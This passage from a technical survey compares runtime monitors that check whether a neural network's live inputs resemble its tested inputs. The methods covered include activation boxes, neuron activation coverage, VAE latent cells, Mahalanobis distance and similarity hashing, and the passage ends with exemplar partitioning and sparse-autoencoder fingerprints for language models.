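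Boxes are cheap. Each one needs two numbers per neuron, regardless of how many inputs it summarises, and adding an input only means widening some of the bounds. They also work with any activation function, not just ReLU. Their weakness is that they treat every neuron separately. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with five inputs, which produce these values in two neurons:

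| Input | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Second neuron | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The first neuron's values range from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second's from 0.2 to 1.0. A live input with the values (0.9, 0.9) falls inside the box formed by these ranges, although no tested input had high values in both neurons.

Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by using several boxes. They separate the inputs by class, group those with similar activations into clusters, and draw a box around each cluster. In the example, one box covers the first three inputs and another the last two, and (0.9, 0.9) lies outside both. The program keeps adding clusters until one more would tighten the groups by less than a threshold τ.

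To test the boxes, they trained networks on some of the classes in each of four image datasets, including MNIST and the German traffic signs, and treated the remaining classes as unfamiliar. On MNIST, creating the boxes for four layers took 8 seconds, plus 159 seconds for clustering, and checking 10,000 images took 2 seconds. With on-off patterns for a single layer, creating the patterns took 48 seconds and checking the images took 17. They also tried octagons, which limit how pairs of neurons vary together and took 121 seconds. Octagons in one layer caught fewer unfamiliar images and raised more false alarms than boxes in four layers.

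Henzinger and colleagues had to use fewer clusters and enlarge every box by 10% on the traffic-sign dataset, because it has fewer than 1,000 training images per class. A record built from a small test set would probably need similar adjustments.

They prove that the monitor never flags an input used to build it. They also prove that every alarm is genuine once the boxes have converged, meaning no further input from a known class would enlarge them. A finite set of inputs can't show that the boxes have converged. To simulate convergence, they added the evaluation images of the known classes to the record, which removed the false alarms on those images, as the first proof guarantees.

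### How much empty space the boxes contain

Wu and colleagues measure how tightly a set of boxes fits. They divide the single large box into equal cells, with as many divisions along each axis as there are inputs. The clustering coverage is the fraction of cells that the smaller boxes touch. In the example, five inputs and two neurons make 25 cells. One small box touches four cells and the other touches three, so the coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. This is a rough measure, since the two boxes fill only an eighth of the large box's area. It is meant to show where changing τ makes a difference, so that developers know which values to try.

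They also draw boxes around the inputs that the network misclassified. If a live input falls only in a box of correct cases, the monitor accepts it. If it falls in both kinds of box, the monitor returns "uncertainty". In all other cases the monitor rejects the input. Frequent uncertain verdicts mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones in that layer.

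The test used 10,000 digits as familiar inputs and 10,000 pictures of clothing as unfamiliar ones. False alarms were rare, but misses were very common, even though clothing looks very different from digits. Smaller clusters reduced the misses, and in most cases false alarms increased only when τ fell below 0.1. This suggests that the usual boxes were much too loose. Shrinking them has a limit, though, because a cluster with a single input produces a box that accepts only that exact set of values.

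Boxes can also support a formal proof about a network that is too large to verify as a whole, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan explain. A verification program tries to prove that no values inside the box can lead the remaining layers to an unsafe output. The monitor then checks that each live input's activations stay inside the box. If the proof succeeds and the monitor raises no alarm, the output is guaranteed to be outside the unsafe set. Developers have to define that set in terms of the output alone, such as steering commands beyond some angle, so the proof can't establish that a command suits the road in the picture.

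### More than one bit per neuron

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) combines the two kinds of record. Three thresholds divide each neuron's values into four intervals, encoded from lowest to highest as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The record stores combinations of intervals, so it captures both how strongly neurons respond and which responses occur together. On-off patterns and a single min-max box are special cases with particular thresholds.

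Using two bits per neuron doubles the number of variables in the BDD, so a limit of 200 variables allows only 100 neurons. Hamming distance also no longer reflects how far apart two intervals are, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out. The neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which have 01 between them, differ in only one. Adding all patterns within Hamming distance 1 to the set would therefore accept some large changes and reject some small ones.

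### What the provably robust monitor guarantees

Cheng developed another form of enlargement after trying activation monitors on a laboratory race track. Slight changes, such as different lighting during the day, caused too many false alarms. He considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for automated driving.

His monitor records every activation that a slightly altered version of a reference input could produce. Developers choose a layer, which may be the input itself, and a maximum change Δ for each value in it. For each reference input, a program then calculates a lower and an upper bound for every monitored neuron. Suppose a monitored neuron computes a − b, and a reference input gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. The result is 0.1, so the neuron is on. If a and b can each shift by 0.1, the result can be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, so the neuron could be on or off, and the monitor stores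 both versions of the pattern. In a min-max monitor, the program widens the box to include the calculated bounds.

The guarantee concerns false alarms. Let G_j(x) be the j-th value in the chosen layer for an input x. If the monitor raises an alarm for x, then no reference input r satisfies

|G_j(x) − G_j(r)| ≤ Δ for every j.

An input never triggers an alarm if there is a reference input whose values at that layer are all within Δ of its own.

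The guarantee doesn't limit misses, because an input far from every reference input can still produce a stored pattern. Even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also doesn't rule out false alarms from larger changes. If the chosen layer is the input, for example, shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels can change many pixel values by more than Δ, even though the scene is the same. Nor does the guarantee show whether the network's answer is correct. Cheng states it for one record that covers all inputs. It could fail with a separate record for each class, because a tiny change could alter the predicted class, and the monitor would then search a record that may lack the pattern.

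On the track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the robust version on 0.125%. At ten images per second, that is an average of one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the robust version still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate, but he gives no detection figures. Some other monitors he tried raised no false alarms but hardly ever gave a warning.

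### Recent comparisons

Small devices still use range checks. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor that reduces a network's behaviour to eight numbers and checks whether each is in its trusted range, instead of checking individual neurons in software. A record this small is easy to build into a chip, but the monitor misses a new kind of input if all eight numbers stay within their ranges.

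The original monitors are hard to place in current rankings because they output only yes or no, whereas AUROC requires a score. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) includes the box monitor in its library of 19 monitors but excludes it from its AUROC comparison for this reason.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) turns the boxes into a graded score. The method counts how many of a live input's values lie outside each box and takes the lowest count, or it adds up how far the values lie outside. When the network's class prediction is uncertain, the method averages the scores for all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. It also monitors convolutional layers by recording each filter's lowest and highest values and the share of the image on which the filter is active.

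They compared this method with others on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Its "far" tests use images very different from the training data, and its "near" tests use similar images from classes absent from the training data. The table gives results for the version of the method that adds up distances and averages over classes. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes.

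| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, graded boxes | AUROC, best other method | FPR95, graded boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.951 | 0.935 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.908 | 0.906 | 34% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 0.951 | 0.965 | 23% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 0.779 | 0.814 | 68% |

Graded boxes are thus competitive with current methods, but no method does well in the hardest test. To catch 95% of the similar but unfamiliar images on ImageNet-1K, graded boxes would flag about two thirds of ordinary images, and the best other method would flag 60%. On two image networks with the newer transformer architecture, the version that counts violations beat all the other methods in the near tests, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83 against 0.80 and 0.79. In the far tests, it was slightly behind the best method.

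These results can't be applied to the strict monitors, because the tables include neither on-off patterns nor the original boxes. The closest substitute is a version of the graded score that uses only the last layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, it reached 0.925 in the far tests, compared with 0.945 when the convolutional layers were added. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the simpler version did better in the near tests, at 0.796 compared with 0.775. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest that earlier layers capture textures and edges, which similar images share.

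A strict box only separates inputs on the list from those off it. The graded score also ranks the inputs outside the boxes by how far out they are, so an operator has to choose a cutoff distance. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) likewise replaces a yes-or-no notion of coverage with a graded one.

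## Measuring closeness to tested inputs in a learned representation

A list of tested states is most useful when states repeat, but continuous values almost never repeat exactly. For example, two photographs taken a tenth of a second apart from a moving car differ in nearly every pixel. A list therefore has to group values, and the borders between groups are partly arbitrary. Every activation in a tested group counts as tested, whether one test or a thousand came near it.

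The alternative is a record that returns a degree of coverage, which is higher when more tested inputs lie nearby. Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring closeness, as the two photographs show, so researchers measure it in a learned representation. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, justify this with the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real-world data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but two sevens may differ mostly in a few properties, such as slant and thickness. If a network learns those properties, points close together in its representation should come from similar inputs.

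The measured closeness depends on what the network learned to represent. Suppose developers train three networks on the same road images, one to predict collisions, one to predict steering angles and one to predict pedestrians. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) point out in *Input Distribution Coverage* that each network will represent the images differently. If the steering network discards the difference between a tested kind of pedestrian and an untested one, its activations for the two will be similar.

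### A histogram for each neuron

Neuron activation coverage (NAC), the graded measure that Liu and colleagues proposed, records each neuron's behaviour on reference inputs in a histogram. It measures that behaviour by the neuron's output and by how that output influences the network's decision.

Take a classifier with C classes. Let p be the probabilities it assigns to them, and u the vector that gives every class the same probability, 1/C. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(u‖p) measures how far p is from u. It is 0 when the network has no preference and grows as the network becomes more confident. The derivative ∂D/∂z_i is the rate at which D changes as neuron i's output z_i rises. The neuron's state is

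s_i = σ(z_i × ∂D/∂z_i), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αx)).

The function σ maps the product into the range from 0 to 1, and α controls how steep the function is. A state of 0.5 means the neuron is off or has no influence. With α = 100, an output of 2 gives a state of 0.73 if the derivative is 0.005, and 0.12 if the derivative is −0.01. A record of outputs alone could not distinguish these two cases.

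To build the record, a program runs the reference inputs through the network and sorts each neuron's states into bins. The density κ_i(s) is the share of inputs in the bin that contains s, divided by the bin's width. The coverage of a state is

Φ_i(s) = min(κ_i(s), r) / r,

where r is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. The table shows one neuron with five bins and 100 reference inputs.

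| State | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference inputs | 0 | 5 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Density | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Coverage, r = 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage, r = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Coverage, r = 2.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |

At all three settings, the state of 0.73 is fully covered and the state of 0.12 is not covered. With r = 0.25, five inputs are enough for full coverage, so the record is almost a yes-or-no list. With r = 2.5, only the bin with the most inputs is fully covered.

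For a live input, the monitor looks up the coverage of each neuron's state and averages these values over the layer. If it uses several layers, it adds their averages. It raises an alarm when the total is below a threshold λ.

Averaging makes the score robust to one noisy neuron, but it can also hide a real sign that an input is new. In a layer of 512 neurons, a completely new state in one of them lowers the average by only 0.2%. The score can also miss a new combination of familiar states, such as a clown's red nose, because each histogram describes one neuron on its own.

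### How neuron activation coverage has fared

In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared NAC with 21 earlier methods. They describe FPR95 with the roles reversed, as the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so it is a miss rate. On CIFAR-10, NAC missed 18.3% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 24.3% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40.1% and 50.7%. For both datasets, 1,000 training images were enough to build the record, which is encouraging for developers who want to build one from a much smaller test set.

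Some of NAC's individual results were weak despite its higher averages. With the network trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was only 0.73 on one set of unfamiliar images, photographs of places, and nine of the twelve other methods listed did better.

On ImageNet-1K, NAC's advantage was consistency across network types. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, its average AUROC was 0.953, slightly below the 0.957 of ASH, a method that prunes activations. With a transformer, NAC scored highest, at 0.932, while ASH fell to 0.52, close to chance. The main comparison used only OpenOOD's "far" tests, so it gives little indication of how NAC would do on the "near" ones.

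In one ImageNet test on a single layer, combining output with influence reduced the miss rate from 35.7% to 16.6%. The method is sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, again with one layer, raising α from 100 to 1,000 increased the miss rate from 23.5% to 92.7%, and using 1,000 bins instead of 50 increased it to 40.4%. With too many bins, the histogram fits chance features of the reference sample.

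Other methods have since overtaken NAC. In *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) called NAC the best method on the CIFAR leaderboard among those that work with an already trained network, and reported higher average AUROCs for their own detector on both CIFAR datasets. Their detector uses a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a separate curve for each connection. A training input changes a curve only near the input's own values, so the trained curves record which regions the training data covered. The detector passes a live input through a trained copy and an untrained copy of the network. If most curves respond alike in both, training never reached the input's region, and the detector treats the input as unfamiliar.

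Each curve takes a single number as input, so the basic version also missed new combinations of familiar values. Canevaro and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping the training data by class or similarity and training one network per group.

Yahiaoui and colleagues did not include NAC in their 2026 comparison, but both papers report results on the far tests of the same benchmark. NAC's AUROC was 0.946 on CIFAR-10 and 0.953 on ImageNet-1K, while the graded boxes reached 0.951 on both. Simple lower and upper bounds with a graded score thus do about as well as full histograms.

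*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) adapts NAC to networks that predict a number instead of a class. They trained small networks on ten public datasets and created unfamiliar inputs by shifting ordinary ones by about four standard deviations. On six of the datasets, NAC's score was a better indicator of which inputs had been shifted than two common uncertainty measures. NAC also takes less computation, because one of those measures runs the same network ten times with some neurons randomly switched off, and the other compares ten separately trained networks.

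In seven of the ten datasets, however, NAC's score had the weakest correlation of the three with the size of the network's errors on ordinary inputs. A low score is therefore evidence that an input is unusual, but it does little to identify which ordinary inputs the network gets wrong.

### Cells in a generative model's latent space

Developers can also measure coverage with a separate model that is independent of the monitored network. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses an input into a few numbers called its latent coordinates, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from them. Training pushes the distribution of each coordinate towards a standard bell curve, so developers can easily divide the coordinate's range into intervals of equal probability. The resulting cells serve the same purpose as named conditions such as fog and night. Developers don't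 need access to the monitored network's internals, and the record stays valid when they retrain that network.

Byun and Rayadurgam cut each of eight coordinates into three intervals, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. Their manifold coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test input. Images of a single handwritten digit covered between 14% and 30% of the cells, and images of all ten digits covered 83.6%. Neuron coverage was about 73% in both cases, so it did not distinguish a narrow test set from a varied one.

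Counting whole cells soon becomes impossible. Dola and colleagues report that some of the latent spaces they studied have about 10⁸¹ cells. Their own measure, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), counts t-way combinations of intervals instead, as combinatorial testing does with named conditions. It works as follows:

1. An OOD detector removes unrealistic test inputs.
2. The encoder converts each remaining input into coordinates.
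3. The program ignores coordinates that hardly vary with the input, because they carry no information.
4. It finds the interval for each remaining coordinate and records the combinations that occur.
5. It divides their number by the number of combinations that realistic inputs could produce.

In the paper's example, the test set is four small black-and-white images. The detector removes one that is entirely black. The VAE has five useful coordinates with four intervals each, so at t = 1 there are 20 possible settings. The three remaining images cover 11 of them, or 55%.

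To see whether IDC responds to variety, Dola and colleagues used images of simple shapes with five known features, such as size and position. They compared adding images with a new feature value to adding about nine times as many images with only old values. The new values raised three-way coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. Rotation was an exception, partly because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

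They also found a near-perfect correlation between IDC and the number of test inputs that a network gets wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems because each test set in the series contained the previous one, so neither number could fall.

Dola and colleagues designed IDC to judge test sets, and a live monitor would need different settings. One of their VAEs for MNIST has nine useful coordinates. They divided each coordinate into 20 intervals and measured coverage for three coordinates at a time, so each choice of three has 8,000 cells. With 10,000 test images, each cell would hold 1.25 images on average, and if the images fell at random, about 29% of the cells would be empty. A live image falls into 84 cells, one for each choice of three coordinates, and about 24 of them would be untested even for an ordinary digit. A monitor that raised an alarm for any untested cell would therefore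 do so for almost every image. With four intervals per coordinate, each choice of three would have only 64 cells, nearly all of them covered, and the monitor would hardly ever raise an alarm.

A live monitor would also need the OOD detector in step 1, because an encoder assigns coordinates to any image, however strange, and these may fall in tested cells. *TEASMA* (2023) notes that, unlike coverage measures based on a network's neurons, IDC counts only in-distribution inputs. The monitor would have one alarm for inputs that the detector flags as unrealistic and another for realistic-looking inputs that fall in empty cells, which testing did not cover. The detector also takes up most of the computing time. For 10,000 MNIST images, it took 8,216 seconds, and everything else took about five. On CIFAR-10 images, a faster detector took 0.09 seconds per image instead of 1.17.

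### A monitor for taxiing aircraft

Byun and Rayadurgam also tried a VAE as a live monitor in a prototype system that steers an aircraft on the ground. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, describes TaxiNet, a network for this task that predicts the aircraft's distance from the centre line and how far its heading deviates from that line. The images came from a flight simulator, with one type of aircraft on one runway, and varied in position, angle and weather.

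The monitor encodes each image and calculates a confidence score from its k latent coordinates:

conf(z) = (e^(−z₁²/2) × … × e^(−z_k²/2))^(1/k).

The score is 1 if every coordinate is 0, 0.61 if every coordinate is 1, and 0.14 if every coordinate is 2. It depends only on how far the coordinates lie from zero, so the monitor does not use the cells or any record of which tests took place. The score is also highest at the exact centre, but Dola and colleagues explain that real data hardly ever lie there when there are many coordinates.

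The monitor ran in real time with moderate extra computation. Byun and Rayadurgam show scores for an ordinary view and for views of the runway's end, its edge and skid marks. The scores roughly matched how common each kind of view was in the training data. They give no rates of misses or false alarms, and they leave ways to evaluate the score to future work.

### Distance scaled by the spread of the data

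Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each neuron normally varies and which neurons vary together. If μ is the average activation vector of the reference inputs, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which stores those variations, the distance of a new activation vector x is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their outputs usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second point is unusual because one neuron is high while the other is low, although each value is ordinary by itself. Checking each neuron separately against a histogram or range would accept both points.

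For a classifier, developers usually calculate one average per class and measure an input's distance to the nearest average. This treats each class as a single cluster. If the tested inputs of a class form two separate groups, the average lies between them, and an untested input near that average will have a very small distance.

Results vary widely between networks. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, Mahalanobis distance separated the training classes from photographs of plants and animals with an AUROC of 0.96 on the transformer but only 0.64 on ResNet-50. To remedy this, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) first scales every activation vector to the same length, so that only its direction counts. This version's FPR95, averaged over many ImageNet models, was 7 percentage points lower than the best previous method's.

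### Codes that similar inputs share

Some hash functions give similar inputs the same code, unlike those in a Bloom filter, which scatter similar items. One method draws random planes through the origin of activation space and stores one bit per plane to record which side the input is on. The chance that a plane separates two inputs is proportional to the angle between them. It is 5% for 9 degrees and 50% for 90 degrees.

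With 16 planes, two inputs 9 degrees apart get the same code 44% of the time, so a monitor that requires a match would often raise false alarms. If it stores eight independent codes per input and accepts a match in any of them, it matches the similar input 99% of the time. But accidental matches also become more common. Suppose 10,000 tested inputs all lie at 90 degrees to a live input, so that none resembles it. The chance that at least one of them matches is about 14% with one code and about 70% with eight.

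Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues (2018), in *A neural data structure for novelty detection*, took a graded version of this idea from the fruit fly. In their simplified model, the fly recognises a new odour in four steps:

1. The odour produces 50 numbers, one for each type of smell receptor.
2. About 2,000 cells each add up roughly six of these numbers, chosen at random.
3. Only the 5% of cells with the highest totals respond. Similar odours activate many of the same cells.
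4. One output neuron reads 350 of the cells, of which about 20 respond to any given odour. Each connection starts with a weight of 1 and drops to 0 once its cell has responded. The novelty of an odour is the share of its active cells whose connection is still at 1.

If 15 of a new odour's 20 active cells also responded to earlier odours, its novelty is 5/20, or 0.25. Recordings from real flies exist for only a few pairs of odours. In those pairs, the neuron responded more weakly when the model predicted that the two odours would share more cells (correlation −0.94).

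A program can do the same with activation vectors. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the novelty score with the true distance to the nearest stored item. On 5,000 image descriptions, the correlation was 0.535 for the fly's method, 0.345 for an earlier similarity-preserving filter and 0.002 for an ordinary Bloom filter. Even the fly's method therefore gives only a rough guide to distance, and Dasgupta and colleagues did not test whether its score predicts a network's errors.

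The filter fills up as odours are stored. After 50 unrelated odours, only about 5% of the 350 connections would still be at 1, so even a completely new odour would score about 0.05. The fly avoids this by letting unused connections recover, so it gradually forgets old odours. A coverage record should keep every test that is still valid, so it needs more memory as testing continues. Dasgupta and colleagues used 30 positions per stored item. Even at that size, if each item switches off 40 positions at random, an unrelated input scores only about 0.26 when the filter is full.

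*A neural theory for counting memories* extends the idea to estimating how often something has occurred. This would help if the system must pass several tests on a kind of input before that kind counts as covered. But the counter distinguishes only one, two, three and many, which is too coarse for a rule that requires 59 successes.

### Memory, running cost and typical errors

The illustrative sizes below assume 10,000 tested inputs and, for methods that read the network, a layer of 512 neurons and ten classes. They exclude the VAE itself.

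| Method | What it stores | Size | Work per live input | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC | 50 bins per neuron | 51 kB | A backward pass to get the derivatives, then 512 lookups | Misses new combinations of familiar states |
| IDC, nine coordinates, t = 3 | One bit per combination of intervals | 84 kB | Encoding, 84 lookups and an OOD detector | False alarms with narrow intervals, misses with wide ones |
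| Mahalanobis distance | Ten averages and a covariance matrix | 1 MB | A matrix multiplication | Misses inputs in gaps between groups |
| Eight 16-bit codes | One bit per possible code | 66 kB | 128 weighted sums and 8 lookups | Misses through accidental matches |
| Fly-style filter | 30 bits per tested input | 38 kB | Random sums and about 40 lookups | Misses more as it fills up |

Storing all 10,000 activation vectors would take about 20 MB. Most computers can hold that easily, so compression matters mainly on small devices and for much larger test sets.

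The number of tests can be a tighter limit than memory. With 512 neurons, the covariance matrix cannot be inverted without at least 513 reference inputs, and a reliable estimate needs many more. With too few, the matrix underestimates the normal spread in some directions, so ordinary inputs appear far away. Liu and colleagues needed 1,000 images for their histograms on the older networks but used 50,000 for the transformer.

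## Mapping what a language model's test set covers

Several of the earlier monitors store a separate set of patterns, boxes or averages for each class, so they depend on a classifier's fixed list of answers. A large language model (LLM) has no such list, because it writes text in response to almost any request. It reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces one activation vector per token. A test set of 10,000 prompts with 100 tokens each therefore produces a million vectors per layer, and the coverage record has to group them without labels.

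### Regions around stored exemplars

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, groups activations by their distance from stored examples. Exemplar Partitioning (EP) is meant for studying what a model represents, but its output has the form of a coverage record. It works as follows:

1. Take a sample of activations from one layer. Calculate their mean μ and the distances between pairs of them.
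2. Choose a percentile p, and set the threshold θ so that p% of the pairs are closer together than θ.
3. Subtract the mean from each incoming activation a and scale the result to length 1: φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖.
4. Find the nearest stored exemplar, where distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the distance is at most θ, the activation joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region.
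5. Stop when a whole batch of activations adds no new exemplar.

Exemplars never move, unlike the averages that many clustering methods use to represent groups. Rumbelow avoids averages because they shift as members arrive, and a few clusters can absorb most of the data. Fixed exemplars also let testers trace each region back to the text that created it.

The percentile determines how fine the record is. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, Rumbelow's dictionaries range from 226 to 18,674 regions. Each exemplar has 2,304 numbers, so at four bytes per number the smallest dictionary takes about 2 MB and the largest about 172 MB. Checking a token against the largest takes about 43 million multiplications, compared with two billion or more to run the model on that token.

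A coarse dictionary discards much of the information in the activations. With 203 regions on layer 12 of the base model (the version without instruction training), simple classifiers given only how often each region occurred in a text identified properties such as its topic or sentiment with 79% accuracy. Classifiers given the full activations reached 96%. With 20,295 regions, the accuracy rose to about 90% of the full-activation figure. Step 3 also removes the length of each activation, so the dictionary, like on-off patterns, does not record how strong a response is.

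### When the dictionary is complete

Rumbelow built the main dictionaries from the Pile, a large public collection of text. To make a coverage record, developers would use their test prompts instead. A small test set might run out of prompts before step 5 ends the process.

A dictionary that reaches this point may still be incomplete. Rumbelow's batches contain 128 texts of 128 tokens each, or 16,384 activations. If one text in 43 still contained something new, a batch would have a 5% chance of including no such text, and the process stops the first time that happens. Rumbelow describes the criterion as a stopping rule, not a guarantee that later inputs will fit the existing regions, and has not measured how much the dictionary would grow if the process continued until several batches in a row added no new exemplar.

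The number of regions a test set needs depends on the kind of text. With the same threshold on layer 20 of the base model, programming tasks filled 42 regions, mathematics problems 54 and chat conversations 89. This suggests that tests of a chat assistant have to be more varied than tests of a coding tool, though the separate counts don't show how many regions the three kinds of text share.

### How the order of the tests changes the record

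The regions also depend on the order in which activations arrive. Suppose the threshold is an angle of 25 degrees and the tests produce activations at 0, 20 and 40 degrees. In that order, the activation at 0 degrees becomes an exemplar, the one at 20 joins it, and the one at 40 becomes another exemplar. If the activation at 20 degrees comes first, it becomes the only exemplar and the other two join it. The first dictionary covers a live activation at 60 degrees because it has an exemplar at 40, but the second dictionary does not.

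To test how much the order of the data matters, Rumbelow built five dictionaries for layer 12 at each of three percentiles, using the same data in a different order each time. The dictionaries had on average about 4,930, 1,240 and 300 regions at the three percentiles. An algorithm then matched the regions of every two dictionaries. The similarity of two matched regions is the cosine between their average directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical. A region's stability is its average similarity to the regions it was matched with.

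Rumbelow also found a way to predict stability from a single dictionary. If a region has n members, and c measures how well their directions agree (1 if they are all the same), the score is

D = log₁₀(n × c²).

The score's rank correlation with stability was between 0.67 and 0.69. The top-scoring fifth of regions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 across test orders, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth. Large, tight regions are therefore fairly reproducible, but a coverage monitor depends heavily on the small regions at the edge of what testing reached, which tend to have low scores. Developers can make the record reproducible by keeping the tests in the same order, but the regions' boundaries remain arbitrary.

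### Distance from the nearest exemplar

Every activation has a nearest exemplar, however strange the input, so a monitor needs a maximum distance beyond which it treats an input as untested. The abstract of an early version of Rumbelow's paper described the distance to the nearest exemplar as a "free out-of-distribution signal". The current version neither makes nor tests that claim.

The early version did include a small experiment, using dictionaries built from the Pile for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it. Rumbelow took 20,000 activations each from new Pile text, Bulgarian Wikipedia (which is rare in the Pile), and random strings of tokens, then measured how far the activations in each set were, on average, from their nearest exemplar.

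| Percentile | Regions | Threshold θ | Pile text | Bulgarian | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.780 | 0.662 | 0.679 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.822 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.861 | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.796 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.900 | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.843 |

Random tokens were farther away than ordinary text at every setting, but their average distance was still below the threshold θ. A monitor that raised an alarm only above θ would accept a typical activation from a meaningless string. The threshold is very loose, since a distance of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees. A lower cutoff would catch more, but the averages are not enough to tell how many false alarms it would cause. Bulgarian text was barely farther away than Pile text, and at the fourth percentile it was slightly closer.

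The gap between random and ordinary text was wider at layer 4 than at layer 20 (0.088 compared with 0.049, both at the fourth percentile). Rumbelow suggests that later layers pull unusual inputs back towards typical activations. A monitor might therefore work better on an early layer, even though later layers usually represent more of a text's meaning.

This experiment measured distances for single tokens, but an operator has to accept or reject a whole prompt. If each token in ordinary text independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the cutoff, 99% of ordinary 500-token prompts would contain at least one such token. A monitor would have to combine the tokens' distances, for example by averaging them, and an average can hide a short untested passage in a long prompt.

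### Features as a fingerprint of a test set

EP assigns each activation to one region, but a sentence can be about dates, written in French and phrased as a request all at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent such properties separately. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of a list of thousands. In one simple form, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use, it computes

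z = ReLU(xW) and x̂ = zWᵀ,

where x is the activation, z contains the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The same weights W, learned in training, convert activations into features and back. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, a constant λ times the sum of the feature strengths, pushes most of those strengths to zero. Researchers usually have another LLM read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a short label for it.

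If F(x) is the set of features that a test input x activates, the fingerprint of a test set is the union of these sets over all its inputs. Any feature outside the union is a gap. Here is a toy example with six features and three test prompts:

| Prompt | Arithmetic | Percentages | Python | Dates | French | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: what percentage of these socks are red? | yes | yes | | | | |
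| B: what percentage of this thread is blue? | yes | yes | | | | |
| C: write a Python program that sorts dates | | | yes | yes | | |
| Fingerprint | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |

The tests cover four of the six features (67%), and the gaps are French and refusals. Prompt B adds nothing to the fingerprint. If a user asks in French about a date, the monitor raises an alarm because French is a gap. The monitor raises no alarm when a user asks for a Python program that calculates percentages, because a list of single features misses new combinations of tested ones.

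Six yes-or-no entries take six bits. A real list of 65,536 features would take only 8 kB, although the monitor would also need the SAE to compute each live input's features.

### Three studies of gaps in datasets

Three studies from 2026 compare datasets in this way: the one by Li and colleagues, *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026), and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which presents a set of SAEs for the Qwen family of models. None of them uses gaps in a fingerprint to raise alarms on live inputs. Other researchers have built gates on SAE features, but that is a separate line of work.

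| Study | What it compares | What counts as a gap | How it combines the tokens of a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohacek and colleagues | Ten benchmarks with the SAE's full list of features | A feature that the tests hardly activate | Average strength |
| *Qwen-Scope* | One benchmark with another | A feature found in only one of them | Last token only |
| Li and colleagues | Training data with a larger collection for the same task | A feature missing from the training data | Highest strength |

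For several open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, Bohacek and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, which are standard test sets for LLMs. Let s_c,i be the average strength of feature c over the tokens of test item i. The coverage of c in a benchmark is the sum of s_c,i over all items, divided by the mean of that sum over all features. A value of 1 means the benchmark covers the feature as much as it covers the average feature. The researchers averaged these values over the ten benchmarks and counted a feature as missing if its average was close to zero.

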